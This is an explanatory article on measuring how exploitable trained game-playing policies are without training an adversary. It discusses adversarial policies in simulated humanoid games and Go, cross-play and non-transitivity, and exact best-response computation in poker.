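# Estimating How Vulnerable a Trained Policy Is to Adversarial Opponents Without Training an Adversary

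## What is being estimated, and why not simply train an adversary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the program observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the network's weights and use the policy, for example, to control a robot or play a board game.

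Some environments contain two agents with opposing goals. The clearest case is a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or a penalty shootout, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Developers often train policies for such games by self-play, in which the learner plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against a partner that trains alongside it if the two roles differ. This always gives the learner an opponent near its own level, without the need for human experts. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go.

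Such a policy can beat every opponent its developers have and still lose reliably to one trained solely to beat it. Researchers call that opponent an adversarial policy and the frozen policy its victim. An adversarial policy only makes moves that the game allows; it does not tamper with the victim's sensors or code. The obvious way to find out whether a policy has this weakness is to train an adversary against it. But training takes computing time, and an adversary's failure to win is little evidence that the weakness is absent, so it would be useful to know how much one can learn without training one.

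### Best response and exploitability

Let $v(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average payoff of a victim $\pi$ against an opponent $\sigma$. When the victim is frozen, finding the opponent strategy that minimizes $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is a one-player problem. That strategy is the best response to $\pi$.

To judge how bad the resulting payoff is, one needs a yardstick. The usual one is the value of the game, $v^*$, the average payoff that perfect play guarantees whatever the other side does. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors it is 0. Exploitability is the victim's shortfall from that value in the worst case:

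$$e(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the opponent class, the set of opponents over which one takes the worst case. If $\Sigma$ contains every strategy the rules permit, $e(\pi)$ is never negative, and it is zero only for a policy that guarantees the value. Two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. As Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, an adversary therefore could not exploit a victim playing its part of an equilibrium. Restricting $\Sigma$ to fewer opponents cannot increase $e(\pi)$, because the minimum over a subset of opponents cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them.

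In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, and the victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, so it averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a game. Always playing rock would average 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors would average 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A mix of moves scores a weighted average of these three numbers, so it can't do better than always playing paper. Paper is therefore the best response, and the victim's exploitability is 0.3.

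Now suppose the tester has only two opponents, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. The victim beats both by at least 0.1 a game. With $\Sigma$ restricted to these two, the formula gives $e(\pi) = -0.1$, which makes the policy look better than perfect. That conclusion is badly wrong because $\Sigma$ leaves out paper.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for caring about the worst case in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. First, a player with zero exploitability who takes each role half the time can expect at least a tie against any opponent. Second, they observe that in complex games, players with low but positive exploitability still tend to win reliably in practice.

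A related quantity, NashConv, judges a pair of policies, one for each seat at the table. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, first take each policy's shortfall against its own best response $b(\pi_i)$,

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)),$$

and then add the two: $\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1 + \delta_2$. In a zero-sum game $v_1^* = -v_2^*$, so the values cancel, and NashConv is simply the sum of what the two best responders earn. That is convenient, because working out $v^*$ is in general as hard as solving the game. Dividing NashConv by the number of players gives the exploitability that most papers report; *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) both use an average of this kind.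 With the 50/30/20 player in both seats, each best responder earns 0.3, NashConv is 0.6 and the average is 0.3 again.

In a game like chess, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues note, although they are not equally good. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to find, for instance how much training it takes. A policy's vulnerability therefore has two parts, the size of the worst loss and the effort an opponent needs to inflict it, and a method may provide information about only one of them.

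The definition also depends on the game being zero-sum. When players share some interests, an opponent that minimises the victim's payoff may have to sacrifice its own, which *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls self-sabotage. Such losses are not evidence of a defect in the victim, since someone willing to crash can exploit even an optimal driver.

Self-play does not guarantee a small $e(\pi)$. In rock-paper-scissors, if a learner favours rock, its copy learns to play paper, the learner moves to scissors, the copy moves to rock, and the two keep cycling. Rudolph and colleagues warn that self-play can end in maximally exploitable policies in games where players move simultaneously or hide information from each other. Over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exact calculation, however, they found that plain, well-tuned self-play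 methods did at least as well as the game-theoretic methods they tried, and usually better. A policy's training history therefore doesn't establish whether its $e(\pi)$ is small, so $e(\pi)$ has to be measured.

### The humanoid experiments

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the problem in its present form in *Adversarial Policies*. They attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained and released for four games between simulated robots. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

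In Kick and Defend, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalkeeper. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins. Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged bodies. The release contained three trained policies for Kick and Defend, one for You Shall Not Pass, three for Sumo Humans and four for Sumo Ants. Policies for the same game differed in their random seed, the number that determines the random events in training.

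According to the paper, the victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. (Gleave, in conversation, later put the range at 500 million to two billion.) The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% of the paper's lower figure. Each adversary started from random weights and learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It could observe the victim's behaviour but not its weights. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

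In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker from the victim's own training. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up, and the runner fell over. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend behaved similarly and also won more often than the ordinary opponents against the median victim. Falling over loses at once in sumo, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked against one victim, which toppled in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best ordinary opponents. The adversary did poorly in Sumo Ants.

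To check whether the victims would lose to any opponent that behaved strangely, Gleave and colleagues also played them against one that moved at random and one that did not move. These two opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but as often as 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend. Testing with only these two would have given some warning about the kickers but none about the runner in You Shall Not Pass, which lost six games in seven to a trained adversary. Human judgement would not have helped much either, because the adversaries, as Gleave remarks, do not look like challenging opponents to people.

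The paper describes the attack as putting a lower bound on exploitability, which is straightforward in a symmetric game. You Shall Not Pass is asymmetric, however, and nobody knows its value, so the rules might simply favour blockers. The win rates do show that the runner and the opponent it trained with were not in equilibrium. If a win counts as 1, the runner scores 0.53 against its training partner and 0.14 against the adversary, so the pair's NashConv is at least 0.39. This alone doesn't show that the runner is at fault, but the same runner beats the same adversary 99% of the time when the adversary's position is hidden from it, which suggests that it is.

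### Filan's question

In 2020 Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, interviewed Gleave about these results. They discussed non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A. In the humanoid games, for example, the sighted runner does far better than the blindfolded one against normal opponents, but the blindfolded runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the sighted runner. Filan reasoned that if policies could be ranked from worst to best, training against the best would be enough. Since they can't be, a developer might want to know before deployment how vulnerable a policy is "without actually training an adversarial policy". He guessed that this would be difficult, "especially if you don't know what model class your opponents might be using".

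A model class is a family of policies that an opponent could be running, such as all neural networks of a certain size and type. Filan was worried about the model class, which is $\Sigma$ in the notation above. The tester with rock and scissors has the wrong $\Sigma$, and the developers of the humanoids had a similar problem, because their opponents all stood up and tried to play.

Gleave suggested several approaches without much confidence in any of them. One can repeat self-play with different seeds, or train a whole population, and then look for non-transitivity among the resulting policies. He said that finding it should cause concern, but that if it is absent, one has still explored only a small part of the possible policies. He called verification, the attempt to prove properties of a network mathematically, an active field but still very challenging, more so when the environment is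 unknown and not differentiable (so that one can't use calculus to trace how a small change in an action alters the outcome). Filan later wished for better interpretability, meaning methods for reading a network's internal workings. Gleave agreed that such methods could give some assurance before deployment, since a search for adversaries can never show that none remain.

Gleave also described an extreme case in which an optimal policy is given a detector for one particular opponent and resigns whenever it meets that opponent. This policy is as exploitable as a policy can be, yet it plays perfectly against everyone else. A tester who just runs matches will find the flaw only if that opponent is in the pool. Gleave said that self-play does not build such detectors on purpose, but he suspected that something a bit similar happens, with small regions of policy space that training never visited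 and in which the victim fails.

### What a trained adversary costs, and what its failure means

Training adversaries against the humanoids took little compute. Gleave told Filan that the experiments run on a desktop PC in under 24 hours, though that excludes the random sample of 100 training settings his group tried beforehand. Bigger games take more compute. Timbers and colleagues trained approximate best responses in chess and Go over one day, using 64 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and four more for learning. They did no tuning for these games because the runs required too much compute.

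A new adversary also has to be trained for every new version of the victim. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had before the extra training.

The computation needed to train an adversary might be acceptable. The more serious problem is that an attack can fail because the victim is sound or because the attacker is poor, and the attack itself can't show which. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess and attacked it at several stages of its training. The attacker beat the version from 50,000 training batches but failed against versions from 100,000 onwards. Yet the finished program could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine,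 at any setting above level five, so opponents that can beat it almost certainly exist. A few matches against an existing engine were therefore more informative than a day of training an attacker. Timbers and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to its never chancing on a first win, which left it with nothing to learn from.

Whether training finds an exploit also depends on the adversary's initial weights. Gleave told Filan that his group had tried starting from an ordinary opponent, which already won a good share of its games, but that it did not improve further. The same method found the exploits when it started from random weights. Someone who had tried only the ordinary opponent, which seems the more sensible starting point, would have wrongly reported that the victims were robust.

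Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) then attacked the released humanoid policies with stronger methods in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. Their own method trains a second network to imitate the victim and gives the adversary that network's prediction of the victim's next move. They compared two variants of this method with the method of Gleave's group and a later one by Guo and colleagues. The table shows the share of 1,000 games that each opponent won.

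| Game | Ordinary opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues, two variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85%, 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58%, 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73%, 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2%, 3% |

The first method alone would have suggested that the kicker could be made to lose about half its games, when it can be made to lose nearly nine in ten. The table's figures also differ from those in the original paper. In You Shall Not Pass, the rerun of the 2019 method reaches 56%, against the 86% that Gleave's group reported, even though the release contains only one runner to attack. In Sumo Humans, some of the gap probably comes from scoring, because Gleave's group changed a rule under which a player who falls untouched gets a tie. You Shall Not Pass has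 no ties, so the 30-point gap there must come from the attackers or their set-up. An estimate that changes this much when someone else repeats the method is an unreliable measure of the victim's vulnerability.

The Sumo Ants row is the hardest to interpret because every adversary wins less often than the ordinary opponent. Bui and colleagues attribute this to how easily the victim can get a draw, which leads the adversary to play for draws too. Gleave's group had proposed that an adversary controlling fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim, and Gleave acknowledged to Filan that four-legged bodies are also harder to topple. Either the ants are robust or nobody has attacked them well, and more failed attacks would not settle which is true.

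Expert intuition has not been a reliable substitute for training an adversary. Gleave said that he had expected the original attack to fail, and that his collaborator Michael Dennis kept trying. Gleave also expected search (looking several moves ahead before acting) to make victims much harder to fool. Yet an adversary trained in *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) beats the Go program KataGo in 72% of games even when KataGo searches ten million positions a move.

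Practice has nonetheless changed little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures the exploitability of its fighting-game agents by freezing them and training a PPO opponent against them, and it also has human players try to beat them. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes head-to-head results as the standard measure in large games of hidden information, and exact exploitability as a measure for games that fit in memory.

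### Lower bounds, upper bounds and proxies

Any single opponent in $\Sigma$ yields a lower bound on exploitability, since $v^* - v(\pi,\sigma)$ cannot exceed $e(\pi)$. This holds regardless of where the opponent came from or how much compute it took to produce. Because $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is estimated from a finite number of games, the bound has a small sampling error, about two percentage points either way for an 86% win rate over 1,000 games. All the trained adversaries above produce lower bounds, and so does a match against Stockfish. A low bound is weak evidence of safety, however many games it is based on.

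An upper bound is a loss that no opponent in $\Sigma$ can exceed, and establishing one requires a proof. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose we can prove only that the victim never plays any move more than half the time. The victim then loses at most 0.5 a game on average against any opponent, so $e(\pi) \le 0.5$. Combined with the lower bound of 0.3 from playing paper, this places $e(\pi)$ between 0.3 and 0.5. A computed guarantee of this kind is called a certificate. It holds only under its assumptions, so a certificate for a class $\Sigma$ that leaves out paper would be as uninformative as the tester's two matches.

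A proxy is a quantity that one expects to rise and fall with exploitability, with no proof that it does. The frequency of the victim's favourite move caps the loss, as just shown, but it is a poor proxy, even though a more predictable player might seem easier to exploit. The frequency is 50% for the 50/30/20 player, for a player who mixes 50/25/25, and for one who splits evenly between rock and scissors, but their exploitabilities are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. A proxy may still be useful if it takes little compute and has tracked exploitability across many policies, but establishing that it has requires someone to have computed exact best responses or trained adversaries for comparison.

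A method does without a trained adversary if nobody fits a new opponent to the victim. Searching the game tree against the frozen policy therefore qualifies, as does playing it against existing policies, analysing its network or fitting a statistical model to predict its failures. The amount of computing does not matter, so a week of tree search is allowed but even ten minutes of training an opponent is not. Local best response, a test from computer poker, qualifies because it attacks a policy with a shallow search and a hand-written rule for judging positions. The method of Timbers and colleagues grew out of it but does not qualify, because it replaces the hand-written rule with a network trained against the victim. An adversary trained to attack some other victim counts as an existing policy, provided that nobody trains it further.

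## Do matches between existing policies reveal the vulnerability?

Gleave suggested to Filan that a developer could run self-play several times with different seeds, play the resulting policies against each other and look for non-transitivity. Researchers call matches between separately trained policies cross-play. The developer can also include checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so playing 1,000 games per pair takes 45,000 games and no further training.

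Playing policies against each other takes little compute only if the policies already exist. Training one more seed of a humanoid victim would have taken over thirty times as many time steps as training the adversary, so a developer with one finished policy and nothing else would do better to train the adversary. But projects usually leave checkpoints and discarded runs behind, and matches between those take very little compute.

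### Splitting the results into ratings and cycles

Suppose the game is symmetric, a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Let $M_{ij}$ be the average margin by which policy $i$ beats policy $j$, so that $M_{ji} = -M_{ij}$. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split a table of such margins into two parts. Each of the $n$ policies gets a rating, which is its average margin over the whole pool, counting 0 against itself:

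$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j M_{ij}$$

The difference between two ratings is a prediction of the margin between those policies. Whatever the ratings fail to predict is the cyclic part, $c_{ij}$:

$$M_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

To check for a cyclic part, take any three policies and add up the margins around the loop, $M_{ij} + M_{jk} + M_{ki}$. The ratings explain the table completely if and only if this sum is zero for every three policies. (Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same algebra to the logarithm of the odds of winning, which turns the ratings into Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have.)

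Here are two possible sets of results for three policies A, B and C.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ratings of A, B, C | Sum around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0 |
| Cyclic | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |

In the ranked case, A's rating is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2, B's is (−0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0, and C's is −0.2. The difference between two policies' ratings is exactly the margin of their match. In the cyclic case, C beats A by 0.2 instead of losing by 0.4. Every rating is then zero, so the ratings wrongly predict a tie in all three matches.

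In a symmetric game, a policy that loses to another by some margin has an exploitability of at least that margin. In the ranked case, this gives lower bounds of 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so a developer could deploy A without having seen it lose. In the cyclic case, the bound is 0.2 for all three, so whichever policy the developer deploys has a known weakness.

Balduzzi and colleagues point to a cycle in published results for the Go program AlphaGo. A version that used its value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version that used its policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat the program Zen in practically every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60%. Elo ratings rank the policy-network version first of the three and predict that it beats the value-network version in 59% of games. It won only 30%, so a developer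 who chose by rating would have picked a program that usually loses to a lower-rated one.

### Policies outside the table

If we add a fourth policy, D, to the ranked case and D beats A in every game, A's exploitability is 1, the largest possible value. The match results between A, B and C do not change, and their ratings still fit those results perfectly. The three-policy table is therefore compatible with any exploitability for A between 0 and 1.

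D doesn't have to create a cycle, either. If D also beats B and C, the four policies have a clear order and A is weaker than it looked. But if D loses to B and C, it is a specialist, like the humanoid that lies on the ground.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to show how a limited pool of policies can mislead. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. They prove that the whole game, including every policy a network could represent, can be split into a ranked part and a cyclic part, but they also say that a finite pool supports no strong conclusion about that game without further assumptions. Enlarging the pool doesn't widen the range of play it covers if the new policies behave like existing ones or mixtures of them. Fifty near-identical policies trained from different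 seeds can therefore be less informative than three policies with different styles.

Gleave told Filan that non-transitivity seems to depend on the class of policies considered as well as on the task. Before his experiments, he would have guessed that a penalty shootout was mostly transitive.

### How much a pool finds in practice

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's weakness shows up in matches against an existing pool. They used 43 rock-paper-scissors programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s, in which each game lasts 1,000 rounds. Each program's largest average loss to any of the 43 was 316 points, averaged across programs. They then trained eight opponents against each program, using two learning algorithms with four lengths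 of memory, and the best of the eight won 420 points on average. The largest losses in matches between existing programs were therefore 75% of the losses to trained opponents, and for most programs the share was between 50% and 100%.

This is a favourable case for cross-play. Different programmers wrote most of the programs independently, and the organisers deliberately included some weak ones. Many of the programs adapt to their opponent's past moves during the game, so they can exploit a weakness that nobody designed them to attack. A pool of frozen networks from a single training method lacks both this variety and this ability to adapt. The 420 points are also only a lower bound, since better training might have won more.

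The evidence from the humanoid games is mixed. Against two of the three Sumo Humans victims, the best ordinary opponents did better than the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained, but in You Shall Not Pass the only ordinary blocker did much worse than the adversary.

A pool of opponents is useful mainly for showing a policy's worst result, which the average can hide. In the rock-paper-scissors pool, the program Phasenbott won 232 points a game on average and Shofar won 152. But Phasenbott lost 112 points to its toughest opponent, while Shofar lost only 17 to its own.

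### False alarms

A cyclic part can appear even when the players form no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe three players of whom the first narrowly beats both others, while the second beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose the margins are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The sum around the loop is 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.9, larger than in the purely cyclic example above, although the players have a clear order. The ratings are 0.07, 0.27 and −0.33, so the second player is rated above the first, who beats it. A tester should therefore look for actual losses, especially by the policy about to be deployed, and treat the size of the cyclic part only as a reason to investigate further.

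Sampling noise can also be mistaken for real structure. *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives a cross-play table for attackers and defenders that trained against each other on code security, with 120 attempts per cell. In an asymmetric table like this, the counterpart of the cyclic part is the interaction, which is what remains after accounting for each attacker's and each defender's overall strength. Its variance was six times what chance alone would produce, so overall strength did not fully explain the results. *Peer Pressure* also warns against counting "incomparable" pairs of checkpoints, in which each does better than the other against at least one opponent. In shuffled tables, an average of 14 of the 15 pairs were incomparable, so the count is useless as a sign of real structure.

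Taking the worst result from a noisy table also exaggerates the loss. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors uniformly at random can't lose on average to anyone, yet Lanctot and colleagues measured a worst loss of about 9 points for such a player. They attribute this to picking the maximum of many noisy estimates and to the predictability of computer-generated random numbers. Playing a fresh set of games against the worst opponent and reporting only those results corrects for the noise.

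### Does non-transitivity fade with skill?

This might matter less for very strong policies. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of non-transitivity among strategies at that level. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles of play each counter some others. It narrows towards the top because few styles survive against excellent opponents, and towards the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

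The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each strategy uses its early moves to place stones in a pattern that encodes its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the other half of the board. It then plays to win or lose according to a table fixed in advance. The rules allow this, though no sensible player would do it. It resembles Gleave's example of an optimal policy that resigns to one particular opponent.

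To test the idea, they built pools of about 1,000 players for games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players were search programs with different depths and seeds, including some that tried to lose. For each pool they computed an equilibrium mixture of its members, set aside the players in that mixture as the top cluster, and repeated this on the rest. Clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at high and low skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

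Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *JiangJun* also counts three-way cycles and finds most of them among players with average win rates between 40% and 60%. But a player who beats $k$ of $n-1$ opponents can belong to at most $k(n-1-k)$ such cycles, a limit that is highest when the player beats half the opponents, so even random results would tend to concentrate cycles among players with middling win rates. Czarnecki and colleagues also included 900 StarCraft II agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, but caution that the shape of that pool reflects how AlphaStar trained rather than StarCraft itself.

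If the account is right, matches between strong, fully trained policies should give nearly transitive results. A tester should expect this whether or not somebody could build an adversary, so finding no cycles is little reassurance. A cycle among the strongest policies is more surprising than one among half-trained checkpoints and deserves more attention.

Under this account, a policy that beats every human can still be unsafe, as the KataGo result shows. The top of the shape is equilibrium play. A search program can reach it in tic-tac-toe, but a Go program can be far better than any person and still be far below equilibrium. The account also allows upsets. In its simplest version, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, but Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games are less orderly. Their clusters guarantee only that a higher cluster as a whole does at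 least as well as a lower one, so an individual poor strategy could still beat an excellent one.

### Why an equilibrium player is a poor probe

The strongest available opponent may not be the best one to add to a pool. Timbers and colleagues tried something close to adding such an opponent in Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its opponent came from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium by repeated passes through the game tree. After 1,000 passes, the CFR+ strategy was practically perfect, with an exploitability of about 0.00001.

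CFR+ beat the A2C agent by 0.72 a game from either seat. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. NashConv covers both seats, so the comparable figure for CFR+ is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. A tester who relied on this match would have found only 30% of the agent's exploitability.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. It breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every game to paper. In general, an equilibrium player gains only when the victim makes a move that is bad against equilibrium play. If the victim makes reasonable moves in the wrong proportions, the equilibrium player gains nothing, although a best response could gain a lot.

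How much an equilibrium player misses depends on the game and the victim. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, CFR+ won 87% of what could be won from an A2C agent. A tester could not have known from the match result alone whether CFR+ had missed a little or a lot. Strong opponents are more useful in games like chess, where nothing is hidden and any player good enough to punish a losing move can win. This is why Stockfish could expose weaknesses in the chess program that a trained attacker had missed.

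### Blind spots that seeds share

A more useful pool would contain opponents that play differently from the victim, and policies trained from different seeds may not differ enough. Filan observed that in self-play a learner's opponent begins as a copy of the learner, with the same blind spots. Gleave added that even separate networks can share a blind spot that neither has any incentive to fix, because the other never exploits it. Several runs of the same method can then produce policies that all have the same weakness and never attack it in each other, so cross-play between them would not reveal it.

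Evidence from Go shows that even programs from different teams can share a vulnerability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that trained only against KataGo and won by exploiting its handling of stones connected in a ring. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary plans its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, so it keeps mispredicting the replies. People have since used the same idea to beat several other top Go programs. Ordinary matches between such programs would be unlikely to reveal the vulnerability, because none of them was trained to find it.

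However, seeds don't always share their weaknesses. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), which studies training against a population as a defence, attacked self-play policies in Laser Tag, a small two-player game, and found that some seeds were robust and others were not. This makes cross-play slightly more useful, because a robust seed might expose a weak one, but it also makes attacking one seed a poor substitute for testing the one that will be deployed.

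Changing the training code slightly may not add much variety. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested this in Yokai, a cooperative game. Policies from different implementations of one algorithm cooperated about as well as policies from different seeds of the same implementation. The paper concludes that cross-play between seeds is a reliable stand-in for cross-play between implementations, though it tested only one game and one training method. For adversarial testing, the result suggests that reimplementing the same algorithm is unlikely to produce a very different opponent.

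Cooperative cross-play also measures something different from adversarial cross-play. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies trained from different seeds did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that they had not learned conventions that work only with their own copies. But no policy in the pool was trying to cause a crash, so the result doesn't show how they would do against a driver who was.

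Recent work on large games tends to use cross-play alongside a trained opponent rather than in place of one. *NashPG* (2025) reports 1,024 head-to-head games against each rival method and also trains an exploiter for 10,000 updates. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, has separate tests for cross-play between agents and for training an exploiter against a fixed agent.

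## Can game-tree computation or search stand in for a trained adversary?

A pool of existing policies exposes a weakness in the victim only if one of them happens to attack it. A tester with access to the victim's move probabilities can do better, because those probabilities determine which opponent would beat it. With the victim frozen, only the opponent has decisions to make. In a small game, a computer can find the opponent's best decision at every point, which gives the exact exploitability. In a larger game, it can search a move or so ahead during play and estimate the rest, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

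### An exact best response by hand

Suppose the victim and the tester each put one chip into a pot. The victim gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the tester always gets a queen. The victim can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If it bets, the tester can either fold and lose one chip, or call, and then win or lose two. This victim always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack 60% of the time.

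The tester can't tell a real bet from a bluff, so its response has to be the same for both. In game theory, the two situations form an information set, a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. A good response depends on how often play reaches each one. The victim bets with a king in 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of all hands and with a jack in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the remaining 0.2 it checks with a jack.

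The rest of the calculation works backwards from the ends of the game. After a bet, calling contributes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4 to the tester's average and folding contributes 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, so the best response calls. After a check, the tester wins one chip, which contributes 0.2 and brings the total to −0.2 a hand. The tester loses even with the best response because the game favours the victim, who could win a third of a chip a hand by bluffing with only one jack in three. The victim wins only 0.2 against the best response, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13 chips a hand.

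An opponent who could see the victim's card would fold to every king and call every jack, averaging −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3 a hand. No legal player can see that card, so a program that searched each state separately, as a chess engine does, would overstate what an opponent could win. Weighting the states in an information set avoids this error.

### How far exact calculation reaches

The same procedure works for any finite two-player game, but it has to visit every state. Two-player Texas hold'em, a form of poker, has a limit version that fixes the size of each bet and a no-limit version that lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016), the limit version has about $10^{14}$ decision points and the no-limit version can have over $10^{160}$.

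A decision point covers only what the player to move can see. If you count both players' cards, limit hold'em has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, and a machine that examined three billion a second would take ten years to examine them all. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this time to about a day with four changes that don't make the answer less exact.

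The most important change was to walk through the tree of public events, the bets and shared cards that both players see. At each point, the program keeps a list of how likely the victim is to have arrived there with each possible hand. The program uses the same list for all 1,326 hands the tester might hold, so it doesn't have to look up the victim's strategy again for each one. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

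They also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of play. Comparing every tester hand with every victim hand takes time that grows with the square of the number of hands. If the program first sorts the hands by strength, each hand beats everything the previous one beat and perhaps a few more, so a single pass through the list is enough. With a correction because two players can't hold the same card, this method gives identical results 7.7 times faster.

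Treating equivalent suits as the same shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. This only works if the victim plays equivalent hands identically, which a neural network won't do exactly unless its designers build the symmetry in. The calculation splits into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, so it takes 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

A neural network adds computation because the program has to run the network instead of looking up a stored strategy. At a million decision points a second, a network would need about three years to evaluate $10^{14}$. Rudolph and colleagues scored reinforcement learning policies exactly, but in much smaller games. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{146}$ times as many decision points as limit hold'em, so this kind of engineering is hopeless there.

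### What the exact figures showed

Poker researchers measure losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and the small blind is half as much. A player who immediately folds every hand loses the big blind in one seat and the small blind in the other. The average loss is 750 mbb a hand, a useful benchmark for very poor play. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb a hand.

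Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs connected with the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found values from 135 to 422 mbb a hand. All seven were less exploitable than a program that always folds, but even the least exploitable could lose well over twice what a professional hopes to win. Matches would not have revealed the differences between them. Hyperborean and PULPO were exploitable for 135 and 399 mbb, yet they lost only 3 and 9 mbb a hand to the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, which was itself exploitable for 300 mbb.

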